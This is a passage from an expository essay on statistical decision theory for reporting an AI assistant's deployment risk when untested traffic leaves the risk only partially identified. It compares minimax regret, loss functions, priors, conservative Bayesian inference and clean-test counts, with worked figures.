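These weights far exceed the 19 and 99 we get by counting mistakes regardless of their size. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, explains that mistakes about options that are almost equally good hardly matter once size counts. People using a 5% test rarely adopt an option much worse than the old one, so only a very large weight justifies a test that strict. People who weigh losses three times as heavily as gains would use a 34% test, and people who weigh them equally would adopt whatever looked better in the trial.

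Requiring strong evidence before adopting a new treatment can mean missing a better one. Manski describes a comparison of two decision rules that he made with Tetenov, for a trial with 145 patients in each of two groups. Choosing the treatment that did better in the trial had a maximum regret of 0.01, or one successful treatment lost per hundred patients. Using the conventional 5% test had a maximum regret of 0.05. Its worst case was a new treatment that would help 8 more patients in every hundred, which people following the test would fail to adopt about 60% of the time.

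If releasing an AI system is the new option, a regulator who insists on a 5% test acts as though the loss from releasing a bad system were about 102 times the loss from blocking an equally good one. The convention can also work against safety. If an evaluator assumes that a new version of the assistant is no more harmful than the old one, and raises the alarm only when a 5% test shows otherwise, the same calculation implies that a false alarm is about 102 times as bad as a missed harm. The test favors whichever conclusion the evaluator treats as the default, and I doubt that many people who write "no significant difference" mean to express that preference.

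Tetenov himself doubts that the conventional levels reflect an aversion to loss, and his 2014 paper offers another explanation. Companies often know more about their products than regulators do, and they profit from approval even if the product is bad. A regulator can discourage them from submitting bad products by keeping such a product's chance of approval below the cost of a trial divided by the profit from approval. If a trial costs $5 million and approval is worth $100 million, that limit is 5%. A strict test might then be sensible even for a regulator who thinks both errors equally serious, so we can't simply use the convention's 102 as the assistant's cost ratio.

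### Why the evaluation cannot supply the ratio

The assistant's test results show how often it gave harmful answers. Further research could show how many people act on such answers, what their injuries cost to treat, and how much time the assistant saves everyone else. This evidence helps evaluators choose a ratio, but somebody still has to decide how much inconvenience to a million users justifies preventing one serious injury. Two evaluators who agree on every measurement can disagree about that, and testing the remaining tenth of the traffic wouldn't settle it.

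Manski describes the same division of labour in welfare economics, where values determine what counts as a good outcome and science supplies knowledge of what each policy would do. He quotes Paul Samuelson, who wrote in 1947 that economists may work out the consequences of value judgements they don't share. An evaluator can likewise calculate what follows from a ratio of 1, 9 or 102 without endorsing any of them. Whether evaluators should choose the ratio themselves is a separate question.

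Leaving the ratio out still involves a judgement, because a loss that treats overestimates and underestimates alike sets the ratio at 1. Readers can't easily recover the ratio afterwards. Zellner points out in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts* that a forecaster whose errors have unequal costs may be rational to issue biased forecasts. If an evaluator's figures keep turning out too high, a reader who doesn't know the cost ratio can't tell whether the evaluator is being careful or making mistakes.

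## Which figure does minimax regret give?

Once an evaluator has chosen a loss function and decided how bad underestimating the risk is relative to overestimating it, minimax regret requires only the two ends of the identified range. For the assistant, whose deployment risk lies between 0.009 and 0.109, it gives 0.059 if both errors are equally bad and 0.099 if underestimating is nine times as bad. The figure also depends on how fast the loss grows with the size of the error, and on whether the evaluator measures errors as differences or as ratios, which alone can halve the figure.

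### Equal losses at the two ends

As long as a correct report costs nothing, regret equals loss, so minimax loss picks the same figures.

Call the ends of the range L and U, and let r be a report somewhere between them. The worst underestimate occurs if the true risk is U, and the worst overestimate if it is L. Raising r reduces the loss at U and increases the loss at L, so the larger of these losses is as small as possible when they are equal. If underestimating costs c_u per unit and overestimating costs c_o per unit, that happens when

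c_u × (U − r) = c_o × (r − L),

which gives

r = (c_u × U + c_o × L) / (c_u + c_o).

If overestimating the risk is as bad as underestimating it by the same amount, minimax regret gives the midpoint of the range, which is 0.059 for the assistant. If each 0.01 of error counts as one point of loss, the evaluator loses at most 5 points by reporting the midpoint, but could lose 9.9 by reporting 0.01.

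If underestimating the risk is nine times as bad as overestimating it by the same amount, minimax regret gives (9 × 0.109 + 0.009) / 10 = 0.099, which is nine-tenths of the way up the range. This figure can be too low by at most 0.01, which loses 9 points at nine points per hundredth, or too high by at most 0.09, which also loses 9 points at one point per hundredth. The midpoint could lose 45 points if the true risk is at the top of the range. If overestimating is instead nine times as bad, the figure falls to 0.019.

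Raising an already high ratio changes the figure little. Raising the ratio from 1 to 9 adds 0.04, but raising it from 9 to 102 adds only 0.009. (Tetenov derives the ratio of 102 from a 5% significance test.) Evaluators who agree that underestimating is much worse can therefore report similar figures even if they disagree about how much worse it is.

With squared loss, the evaluator solves c_u × (U − r)² = c_o × (r − L)². Taking square roots of both sides gives the equation for linear loss, with √c_u and √c_o in place of c_u and c_o. A ratio c_u/c_o of 9 therefore has the same effect as a ratio of 3 under linear loss, and the figure is (3 × 0.109 + 0.009) / 4 = 0.084.

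Squared loss penalises large errors more heavily, including large overestimates, so it gives a less cautious figure. A report of 0.099 could be 0.09 too high, which gives a squared loss of 81 points, while an underestimate of 0.01 gives a loss of only 9. Lowering the report to 0.084 brings both losses to about 56. If the evaluator raises errors to higher powers, the figure moves closer to the midpoint, whatever the relative weights on underestimates and overestimates.

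For linex loss, let x be the distance from the report up to U and w the width of the range, both in hundredths. Setting the losses at the two ends equal gives

exp(ax) − ax − 1 = exp(−a(w − x)) + a(w − x) − 1.

The terms −ax and −1 appear on both sides and cancel. What remains is exp(ax) × (1 − exp(−aw)) = aw, and so, with r and U also in hundredths,

r = U − (1/a) × ln[aw / (1 − exp(−aw))].

The result does not depend on the scale factor b. For the assistant, w is 10 hundredths. With a = 0.5 per hundredth (50 if we measure risk in whole units), the reported figure is 0.077, which is 3.2 hundredths below the top of the range. With a = 0.638, the value that gave an underestimate of 0.05 nine times the loss of an overestimate of that size, the figure is 0.080.

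Linex is much less cautious when the range is narrow. If the evaluator assumes that the assistant fails on untested requests at most five times as often as on tested ones, the range is 0.009 to 0.014. Linex with a = 0.638 then gives 0.0116, barely above the midpoint of 0.0115, while linear loss with a ratio of 9 gives 0.0135, still nine-tenths of the way up the range. Linex is therefore a poor choice for an evaluator who wants the same degree of caution at every width.

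### When even a correct figure has a cost

Minimax loss and minimax regret can disagree about a report if somebody scores it against individual outcomes. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2020), in *Robust Forecasting*, work this out for forecasts of yes-or-no events when the forecaster knows only a range for the probability. Suppose an auditor records 1 for each harmful use of the assistant and 0 for each harmless one, and penalises the evaluator by the squared difference between the report and the record. If the true risk is p, the average penalty is

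p × (1 − p) + (p − r)².

Even a perfect report incurs the penalty p × (1 − p), because no single number can match outcomes that are sometimes 0 and sometimes 1. This unavoidable penalty is about 0.097 if the risk is 0.109 and about 0.009 if the risk is 0.009. The highest risk therefore gives the largest total penalty whichever figure in the range the evaluator reports, and reporting 0.109 minimizes that penalty. Minimax loss therefore picks 0.109, and Christensen and colleagues show that it picks the upper end of any range below one half. Minimax regret subtracts the unavoidable penalty, so it gives the midpoint, 0.059.

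An evaluator who used minimax loss under this scoring would report 0.109 even after learning that the lower end of the range was zero. Minimax regret works better here because regret includes only the part of the penalty that the evaluator can influence.

### Differences or ratios

An evaluator might care about ratios instead of differences, and regard a report that is three times too high as equally bad as one that is three times too low. This amounts to using linear loss on a logarithmic scale. The report then has to satisfy r / L = U / r, which makes it the geometric mean of the two ends:

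r = √(L × U) = √(0.009 × 0.109) = 0.031.

This figure is off by at most a factor of 3.5 in either direction. The ordinary midpoint, 0.059, could be up to 6.6 times too high but at most 1.8 times too low.

Christensen and colleagues also consider the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Minimax regret under this score gives 0.051 for the assistant. (Their printed formula for this case needs a minus sign on its right-hand side.)

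| Loss | Cost ratio | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1/9 | 0.019 |
| Linear | 1 | 0.059 |
| Linear | 9 | 0.099 |
| Squared | 9 | 0.084 |
| Linex, a = 0.5 | 5.5 for errors of 0.05 | 0.077 |
| Linex, a = 0.638 | 9 for errors of 0.05 | 0.080 |
| Linear on a logarithmic scale | 1 | 0.031 |
| Linear on a logarithmic scale | 9 | 0.085 |

The choice of scale matters most for rare harms, because their ranges often span several orders of magnitude. Suppose an evaluator can establish only that a model causes some severe harm at a rate between one in a million and one in a thousand uses. The midpoint is about one in 2,000, and the geometric mean is about one in 32,000.

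People who work with rare risks often think in powers of ten, which makes the geometric mean attractive. It suits a reader who will respond only to the order of magnitude, for instance by choosing between security levels that each handle ten times the risk of the one below.

But the geometric mean is very sensitive to the lower end of the range. If better tests lowered that end from one in a million to one in a billion, the geometric mean would fall from one in 32,000 to one in a million, although the evaluator had learned nothing new about the worst case. The midpoint would hardly change. The method fails if the lower end is zero, as it would be if the assistant had passed every test. If the true risk were zero, any positive figure would be infinitely many times too high.

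The geometric mean also depends on whether the evaluator counts failures or successes. The assistant's share of harmless uses lies between 0.891 and 0.991. The geometric mean of those numbers is 0.940, which implies a risk of 0.060. Counting failures in the same evidence gives a risk of 0.031, only about half as large. The midpoint gives a risk of 0.059 either way.

For most harms, it is better to measure errors as differences than as ratios. Ten thousand extra harmful uses in a million hurt about the same number of people whether the expected number was 9,000 or 99,000, so the damage from an error depends on the difference. An evaluator who prefers ratios should be able to justify the lower end of the range as well as the upper end.

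### When the ends are estimates

The calculations so far treat L and U as known. An evaluator who has to estimate them must choose a reporting method before knowing how far off the estimates will be.

Tetenov (2009), in *Measuring Precision of Statistical Inference on Partially Identified Parameters*, solves a simple version in which the evaluator knows the width of the range but estimates its position with a normally distributed error. The estimated midpoint then minimises the largest expected loss for a broad class of loss functions that treat both directions equally. With squared loss, that largest expected loss is

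(standard error)² + (half the width)².

For the assistant, half the width is 0.05 and the standard error after 10,000 tests is about 0.0009. A small reduction in the half-width therefore lowers the worst-case loss more than 50 times as much as an equal reduction in the standard error. Someone who judged the evaluation by the length of its 95% confidence interval would instead value reducing the standard error more, because that shortens the interval about twice as much as an equal reduction in the half-width.

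*Point Decisions for Interval-Identified Parameters* (Song, 2013) deals with the harder case in which the evaluator doesn't know the width of the range either. An earlier version (Song, 2009) concedes that if we knew both ends exactly, the evidence would give no reason to prefer any value between them. Statistical theory can show how to combine uncertain estimates of the ends.

If the width of the range is known and losses are symmetric, minimax regret gives the best estimate of the lower end plus half the width. The assistant's evaluator knows the width if traffic records show that exactly 10% of requests are of untested kinds.

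If nothing limits the width of the range, every method's largest loss is infinite, so plain minimax gives no reason to choose one over another. Deployment risk can't exceed 1, but a similar problem arises when an evaluator wants one method for all future systems, including some that nobody can test. The risk of an untested system could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so no report can guarantee an error below 0.5. Always reporting 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5 for every system, so it satisfies plain minimax even though it ignores every test result. Savage had objected to this kind of behaviour, and *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems* (2023) includes a proof that rules based on the worst outcome keep the existing treatment whatever the data show.

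Song avoids infinite losses by subtracting the unavoidable loss. Regret here is a method's largest expected loss minus the largest loss of somebody who knew both ends of the range exactly but still had to guess where the truth lay between them. Savage's regret instead compares the evaluator with somebody who knows the truth, which would leave the infinite losses in place.

Always reporting 0.5 performs badly under Song's version. For the assistant, it could be wrong by 0.491, when someone who knew the ends would risk an error of only 0.05. Song proves that the midpoint of the best estimates of the two ends minimises the largest regret in large samples. The weights must be equal because any others give a larger error than the midpoint when the truth is at the end with less weight. For example, if an evaluator always reports a point 60% of the way up the range and the truth is at the lower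 end, the error is 60% of the width instead of the unavoidable 50%, and the excess grows without limit as the range gets wider.

Song's method counts each missing outcome as half a failure. For the assistant, this again gives 0.009 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059.

The theorem covers only losses that treat overestimates and underestimates equally, so it doesn't justify reporting 0.099 at a cost ratio of 9. Song's simulations, with 300 and 1,000 observations, also show that the midpoint isn't always best. When the range is narrow compared with the sampling error and one end is estimated more precisely than the other, it can be better to give that end more weight. This hardly matters for the assistant, because both ends come from the same count of failures and have the same sampling error.

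### How much more testing can achieve

Under squared loss, the regret of a method is its variance plus the square of its bias. Dominitz and Manski (2017), in *More Data or Better Data?*, use this to calculate the largest regret of the estimated midpoint when some outcomes are missing:

¼ × [P(observed)² / N + P(missing)²].

Here N is the number of outcomes observed, P(observed) is the share of the population whose outcomes researchers can observe, and P(missing) is the remaining share. The first term comes from sampling error, which is largest when half the observed outcomes are failures. The second term comes from the missing outcomes, which can make the midpoint wrong by as much as half their share.

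The assistant has an observed share of 0.9 and a missing share of 0.1. With 100 tests, the largest regret is ¼ × (0.0081 + 0.01), or about 0.0045, and with 1,000 tests it is about 0.0027. Adding more tests can't reduce the largest regret below 0.0025, which corresponds to an error of 0.05 in the reported figure.

Even this overstates the value of more tests for an assistant that rarely fails. The formula allows for any failure rate on the tested requests, because the evaluator chooses the method before seeing the results. If that rate is 1%, the largest regret is already about 0.0026 with 100 tests. An evaluator who reported the 1% failure rate could have a squared error of about 0.0098, nearly four times the floor for the midpoint.

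The formula assumes that the evaluator knows how much of the traffic is missing from the tests. If they have to estimate that share too, the midpoint is still easy to calculate, but an exact formula for its largest regret appears impossible to derive. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) therefore computes that regret numerically.

Dominitz and Manski's main interest is in how to spend a research budget. Suppose a test costs $1 if it draws only on the kinds of request already covered, and $10 if it draws on all the assistant's traffic, including rare languages and very long conversations. By their formula, the expensive tests have the smaller maximum regret once the budget exceeds

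(10 − 0.9² × 1) / 0.1² = $919.

At that point, 92 tests on all the traffic are about as good as 919 on the easy part. With $10,000, the expensive tests reduce the largest regret to 0.00025, a tenth of the lowest value the cheap tests could reach on any budget. Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey argued similarly in their review of the Kinsey report that an interview with one person who had refused was worth far more money and effort than an interview with somebody new.

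These prices are invented, and some requests may be impossible to sample at all. But the calculation suggests that evaluators who can sample the neglected requests should usually do so long before they run their ten-thousandth test on familiar ones.

### Endpoints that nobody believes

A common objection to minimax regret is that extreme possibilities determine the answer. The assistant's deployment risk can be 0.109 only if it fails on every untested request, which almost nobody would expect of a system that fails on 1% of tested ones. Yet at a cost ratio of 9, any change in that upper end changes the reported figure by nine-tenths as much. The figure would still be 0.099 even if ten experts all thought the true risk was close to 0.01.

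The problem can arise even when tests cover all the traffic. Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann showed in 1950 that, under squared loss, the minimax regret report after N random tests with a failure rate m is

(m × √N + ½) / (√N + 1).

For an assistant that failed once in 100 tests, the rule gives a risk of 0.055. Even after 10,000 tests with the same failure rate, it gives 0.015. The rule pulls the figure towards one half to limit the error for assistants that fail about half the time, where sampling error is largest. This protection has little value for a harm known to be rare.

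The best reply is that the evaluator doesn't have to admit every possibility. As Manski points out, the list of possible states is itself a judgement by the person deciding. A program that he describes, written with Tabord-Meehan, lets users restrict that list before it calculates regret, for instance by limiting how far the missing outcomes may differ from the observed ones. Somebody who finds 0.109 absurd can replace it with an upper end they consider possible:

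| Most that untested requests can fail, relative to tested ones | Range | Figure with equal costs | Figure at a cost ratio of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.009 to 0.109 | 0.059 | 0.099 |
| 20 times as often | 0.009 to 0.029 | 0.019 | 0.027 |
| 5 times as often | 0.009 to 0.014 | 0.0115 | 0.0135 |

A reader who sees a figure of 0.027 next to the limit of 20 knows which assumption to question and can recalculate the figure with a different limit. With linear loss, a uniform prior over the range would give the same figures, but a single risk value computed from a more elaborate prior would be harder to trace back to its assumptions. Readers can check the figure this way only if the evaluator publishes the range, the assumption behind it and the cost ratio. The rule doesn't prevent someone from choosing a limit because it produces a convenient figure.

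A sharp limit is also a crude way to express doubt. An evaluator who sets it at 20 fully allows for a failure rate 20 times as high but rules out one 21 times as high. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, favour minimax regret because a choice with small maximum regret is close to the best available in every possible state. They also mention a compromise for people who have some beliefs about the probabilities but not a complete prior, which is to set upper and lower bounds on the probabilities and minimise the largest average regret those bounds allow.

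Suppose the evaluator will say only that there is at most a 5% chance that the assistant fails more than 20 times as often on untested requests as on tested ones. With linear loss and a cost ratio of 9, the compromise gives 0.027, the same figure as the sharp limit. The figure stays at 0.027 as long as the evaluator puts that chance below 10%. Above 10%, it jumps to 0.099, the same figure as with no limit. To use 0.027, the evaluator therefore has to defend the claim that the extreme cases have a combined probability below 10%, but doesn't have to rule them out.

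## Which figure does minimising expected loss give?

Minimax regret uses only the two ends of the identified range. To minimise expected loss, an evaluator also has to assign probabilities to the values between them. The answer then depends less on extremes that nobody believes, but the evaluator has to get the probabilities from something other than the test results.

The only uncertain number for the assistant is q, its failure rate on the untested tenth of its traffic. Deployment risk is 0.009 + 0.1 × q, so any belief about q is also a belief about deployment risk.

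### Means, medians and quantiles

Under squared loss with equal weights, the expected loss of a report r is the variance of the risk plus (mean − r)². The variance doesn't depend on r, so reporting the mean minimises the expected loss.

Under linear loss, consider raising the report by a tiny step h. If the true risk is above the report, the step saves c_u × h, and if the true risk is below, it costs c_o × h. Raising the report pays as long as c_u times the probability of being too low exceeds c_o times the probability of being too high. The best report is therefore the one for which

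probability that the true risk is below r = c_u / (c_u + c_o).

If loss is proportional to the size of the error, and overestimates and underestimates are weighted equally, the evaluator minimises expected loss by reporting the median. If underestimates are weighted nine times as heavily, the evaluator reports the 90% quantile, the value they think has a 90% chance of being above the true risk.

Under linex loss, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives r = (1/a) × ln(average of exp(a × risk)). When a is positive, r is at least as high as the mean.

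These figures can be far apart even for a single set of beliefs. *Probable Points and Credible Intervals, Part 2* (Bååth, 2015) describes a search for a robot lost along a 120-mile strip of land. Starting at the median means searching a forest where the robot may well be, while starting at the mean means searching mountains where it probably isn't, because the mean balances likely places on either side. Similarly, if an evaluator thinks the assistant is equally likely to fail on every untested request or on none, their mean for the risk is 0.059, even though they are certain that the true risk is a different number.

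### A uniform prior gives the minimax figures

If the evaluator treats every value from 0.009 to 0.109 as equally probable, the mean and the median are both 0.059 and the 90% quantile is 0.099. Minimax regret gives the same figures. The two methods agree for any loss that depends only on the error and increases with its size, whether the figure is too high or too low.

To see why, write ℓ(d) for the loss when the true risk exceeds the report by d, and w for the width of the range from L to U. The possible errors run from L − r to U − r, all equally probable. Raising r slightly removes errors near U − r from this interval and adds errors near L − r, so

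derivative of the average loss = [ℓ(L − r) − ℓ(U − r)] / w.

This is zero when the losses at the two ends of the range are equal, which is also the condition for minimax. A uniform prior therefore gives the same figures as minimax: 0.084 under squared loss with a cost ratio of 9, and 0.080 under linex loss with a = 0.638.

An evaluator who uses minimax to avoid choosing a prior thus reports the same figure as a colleague who chose a uniform prior. A uniform prior implies that the evaluator expects the assistant to fail on half of the untested requests, after seeing it fail on one in a hundred of the others. Few evaluators would say they believe this, so critics can use it against the minimax figure.

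Minimax and the uniform prior no longer lead to the same figure when the loss depends on the ratio between the report and the truth. If the loss is linear on a logarithmic scale, with equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, minimax gives 0.031, but the best report under the uniform prior is still its median, 0.059. The two methods agree again if the evaluator spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of the risk, so that a risk between 0.01 and 0.02 is as probable as one between 0.05 and 0.10. This second prior has a mean of 0.040. An evaluator could describe either prior as treating all values alike, which is an old objection to using a uniform prior to express ignorance.

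### How far the figure moves with the prior

Now suppose the evaluator thinks that higher failure rates are less probable, with the probability density falling in a straight line from q = 0 to zero at q = 1. The mean of q is one third, so the mean deployment risk is 0.009 + 0.033 = 0.042. The probability that q exceeds x is (1 − x)², which equals 10% when x is about 0.68, so the 90% quantile of deployment risk is 0.077.

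The last column of the table uses a more optimistic prior, with density proportional to (1 − q)^98. Its mean is 1%, the failure rate on the tested requests, but it gives some probability to higher rates.

| Loss | Uniform prior | Prior falling to zero at the top | Prior expecting 1% failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, equal costs | 0.059 | 0.042 | 0.010 |
| Linear, equal costs | 0.059 | 0.038 | 0.010 |
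| Linear, cost ratio 9 | 0.099 | 0.077 | 0.011 |
| Squared, cost ratio 9 | 0.084 | 0.065 | 0.011 |
| Linex, a = 0.638 | 0.080 | 0.062 | 0.010 |

All three priors are consistent with the same test results. Under the optimistic prior, the cost ratio hardly matters. Even the ratio of 102 that Tetenov derived from a 5% significance test would raise the figure only to 0.014. An organisation that sets a high cost ratio to be careful can therefore lose nearly all of that caution by using a confident prior.

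Linear loss can also ignore unlikely disasters, because the figure that minimises it is a quantile, which depends on how probable the higher values are but not on how much higher they are. Suppose the evaluator gives a 95% chance that the assistant fails on 1% of untested requests and a 5% chance that it fails on all of them, perhaps because its safeguards don't work in rare languages. If underestimates are penalised nine times as heavily as overestimates, linear loss gives 0.01. The figure would be the same if the chance of total failure were 1% or 9%, but would jump to 1 once that chance passed 10%.

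The mean takes account of both and comes to 0.015. Squared loss with a cost ratio of 9 gives 0.042, four times the linear figure. Under minimax, by contrast, squared loss gives a less cautious figure than linear loss. An evaluator who is mainly worried about a small chance of something terrible should probably not combine linear loss with a prior.

### Why more tests don't correct the prior

People who use priors can usually answer the complaint that priors are subjective by pointing out that evaluators with different starting beliefs come to agree as data accumulate, as long as none of them had ruled out the truth. This answer works well for the failure rate on the tested requests. If the three priors in the table were about that rate, they would hardly matter after 10,000 tests.

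They are priors about q, which no test has measured. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (Jiang, 2016) proves more generally that, with enough data, the posterior (the probabilities after seeing the results) approaches the prior restricted to the identified range. One of Jiang's examples, adapted from Moon and Schorfheide, uses measurements rounded down to whole numbers. More measurements give a more precise estimate of the average rounded number, but the true average can still lie anywhere in an interval one unit wide, and the extra measurements don't change beliefs about where in that interval it lies.

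For the assistant, an evaluator with the uniform prior reports a mean of 0.059, and one with the falling prior reports 0.042. A million more tests on familiar requests, with the same failure rate, would not change either figure. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, reports that the economists Giacomini and Kitagawa call beliefs that data can change "revisable" and the rest "unrevisable".

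Test results can still change the figure if the evaluator believes the failure rates for tested and untested requests are linked. An evaluator who expects untested requests to fail three times as often as tested ones has a mean of 0.012 now, and would have had 0.024 if the tests had found 2% failures instead of 1%. But the tests contain no evidence on whether three is the right multiple, so the figure still depends on a belief that the tests can't revise, which is now about the multiple instead of the failure rate.

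A prior can also make a report look more precise than it is. Under the optimistic prior, deployment risk has a 95% probability of lying between 0.0090 and 0.0127. A reader might think this interval is narrow because of extensive testing, but most of its precision comes from the prior. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) discusses Moon and Schorfheide's 2012 result that intervals of this kind are too narrow by the standards of classical statistics. If the assistant's true risk were 0.05, this interval would exclude it no matter how many familiar requests the evaluator tested.

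One remedy is to put a prior only on what can be estimated from the data. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) does this for models of choice, calculating a posterior for the whole range. The assistant's evaluator would put a prior on the failure rate for tested requests and learn that the range almost certainly runs from about 0.009 to about 0.109. This avoids an arbitrary belief about q but doesn't give a single figure.

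The prior may be worth keeping. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) treats its lasting influence as a way to combine data openly with other sources of information, such as experience. If a company had released twenty earlier assistants and later found that each failed on 2% to 6% of the kinds of request the company had skipped in testing, it would be foolish to ignore that record. A prior based on such a record deserves much more weight than one chosen for mathematical convenience, although the next assistant may differ from the last twenty. The optimistic prior in the table would need similar support before anyone relied on its figure of 0.010.

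### Working with a set of priors

An evaluator who can't defend one prior can use several. Giacomini and Kitagawa's approach, which *SVARs with breaks* (2024) applies to economic time series, is to allow every distribution inside the identified range and report the full set of resulting means. For the assistant, that set is the range itself, 0.009 to 0.109, so a smaller set of priors gives a more useful answer.

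A common rule, gamma-minimax, picks the report whose largest expected loss over the set of priors is smallest. This is the same as minimising expected loss if the set has only one prior, and the same as minimax loss if it contains every prior. Suppose a panel has two members, one with the uniform prior and the other with the falling prior, and uses squared loss with equal costs. Gamma-minimax gives 0.059, the first member's mean, because the first member is less certain and expects the larger loss from any report below 0.059, while a higher report would raise both members' expected losses. If the panel instead minimises the largest expected regret, measured against the best report under each member's own prior, it gets 0.051, halfway between the two means. The regret version seems fairer to a panel, since a member doesn't gain influence just by being less certain.

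Engineers who assess nuclear protection systems and self-driving cars use a related method called conservative Bayesian inference. They state only the beliefs they can support with evidence, then look for the prior that fits those beliefs and is worst for the claim they want to make. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that they do this because, when a car has had few or no failures, conclusions depend heavily on the prior, and details an assessor adds just to complete the prior could make the reasoning dangerously unsound.

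Suppose the evaluator can say only that they are 80% confident the assistant fails on at most 5% of untested requests. The prior that fits this claim and gives the highest mean failure rate puts 80% probability on a rate of exactly 5% and 20% on a rate of 100%. The mean of q is then 0.24, which gives a deployment risk of 0.033. If the evaluator can also justify 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 50%, the highest mean deployment risk falls to about 0.026.

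The worst prior depends on the claim, as Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, emphasise. Suppose the evaluator manages to draw 30 requests at random from the neglected tenth, sees no failures, and now wants to claim that the failure rate there is at most 10%. A failure rate of 100% is no longer the most damaging possibility, because 30 clean tests rule it out. The worst prior now puts its 20% just above 10%, where a system could most easily have passed by luck while still breaking the claim. Confidence in the claim is then at least

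0.8 × 0.95^30 / (0.8 × 0.95^30 + 0.2 × 0.90^30) = 95%.

Thirty clean tests on familiar requests would leave it at 80%.

These priors are deliberately artificial, and they are conservative only if the rest of the model is right. Salako and Zhao (2022) find in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that the usual assumption of independent test outcomes sometimes undermines claims that were meant to be conservative. Missing detail in the data can also undermine such claims. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that should intervene when a car is about to do something dangerous. If its logs record failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers, an assessor who tries to use them cautiously can still be dangerously optimistic.

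Lim points out that the best choice can also depend on whether the evaluator applies the worst case before or after seeing the data. In Lim's example, an official is considering a policy that researchers have studied elsewhere, and believes that its effect at home is zero on average. If the official commits to approving the policy before seeing the study's result, the worst expected loss is zero. If the official instead takes the worst case separately after each possible result and then averages, the loss is positive, and it grows as the study becomes more informative. The second method in effect uses a different worst-case prior for each result, and together these priors contradict the official's original belief.

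Lim recommends taking the worst case after seeing the data only when the set of priors restricts beliefs separately for each identified range. The assistant's evaluator would meet this condition if they were 80% confident in the 5% limit whatever the tests on familiar requests showed. They would not meet it if they believed instead that untested requests fail as often as tested ones on average across all possible test results.

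Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, combine the two ways of handling uncertainty. They use Bayesian or resampling methods to estimate from the data where the range lies, and apply the worst case only to the uncertainty that data can't remove. For the assistant, this amounts to using the minimax figures from the previous section with a small allowance for sampling error.

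### The most alarming theory that is still plausible

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) take a similar approach to a different task, deciding whether to block an AI system's next action. They imagine a committee of wise people, each with a theory of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' predictions can understate the danger if the right member is in the minority, but using the highest prediction can't. Since some theories are far-fetched, Bengio and colleagues consider only those that remain plausible given the data.

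Their more general result uses a set of theories selected from a ranking of most to least probable. A theory is in the set if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk of harm never exceeds the highest risk under any theory in the set.

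Suppose the assistant's evaluator has three theories about the untested requests: the assistant fails on 1% of them (with probability 0.90), on 30% (0.09), or on all of them (0.01). With α = 0.05, the first two theories remain and the bound on deployment risk is 0.039. With α = 0.005, the third also remains and the bound is 0.109. To be 95% sure of keeping a true theory with a prior probability of 0.01, the evaluator would need α below 0.0005. The choice of α therefore has much of the effect on the risk figure that the cost ratio has elsewhere.

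A simpler rule in the same paper picks the theory with the largest product of probability and predicted harm. If observations are independent and the theories predict different data, the chosen theory's prediction will eventually be at least as high as the true risk. The assistant's three theories predict identical results on familiar requests, so this guarantee doesn't apply. The rule would pick the first theory, since 0.90 × 0.010 is larger than 0.09 × 0.039 or 0.01 × 0.109, and would give a bound of 0.010 even if the true risk were 0.039.

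Bengio and colleagues discuss a case like this, in which one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when somebody records that harm occurred. As long as the recording works, no observation can distinguish the two theories, so their relative probability stays the same as in the prior. If α is small enough, both stay on the committee.

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a simulated game where an agent repeatedly picks one of ten options, and the game ends in an explosion if a reward is too high. Each rule blocked options whose estimated chance of an explosion was above some limit. When α was small, the rule that uses it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but the agent earned little. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At middling values, it did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes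 worse. They list preventing excessive caution among the problems they haven't solved.

### How many clean tests are enough?

An evaluator can also use expected loss to decide how much testing to do. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, preprint, July 2026) compares the hypothesis that a model causes a harm at some rate p, which is too high, with the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate, which is acceptable. Kaur chose one half because safety reports most often claim a reduction of that size.

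Let the cost ratio here be the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. As in Jiang and Yang's approval rule, it counts whole mistakes, whatever their size, and deploying has the lower expected cost when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 divided by this ratio. The odds after testing are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the results are for the unsafe model relative to the acceptable one. The likelihood ratio must therefore be no larger than

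τ = 1 / (cost ratio × prior odds).

A run of n tests without harm has a likelihood ratio of [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n. With a cost ratio of 100 and even prior odds, τ is 0.01. The table gives the number of clean tests needed to reach it, and the number needed if the prior odds are ten to one that the model is acceptable rather than unsafe.

| Harm rate considered too high | Clean tests, even odds | Clean tests, ten to one in favour |
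|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 46,049 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, enough for the first row only. The number of tests needed also depends on the prior, but in the first row, making the prior odds ten times worse adds only about 460, so a sceptic and an optimist can settle their disagreement by testing more.

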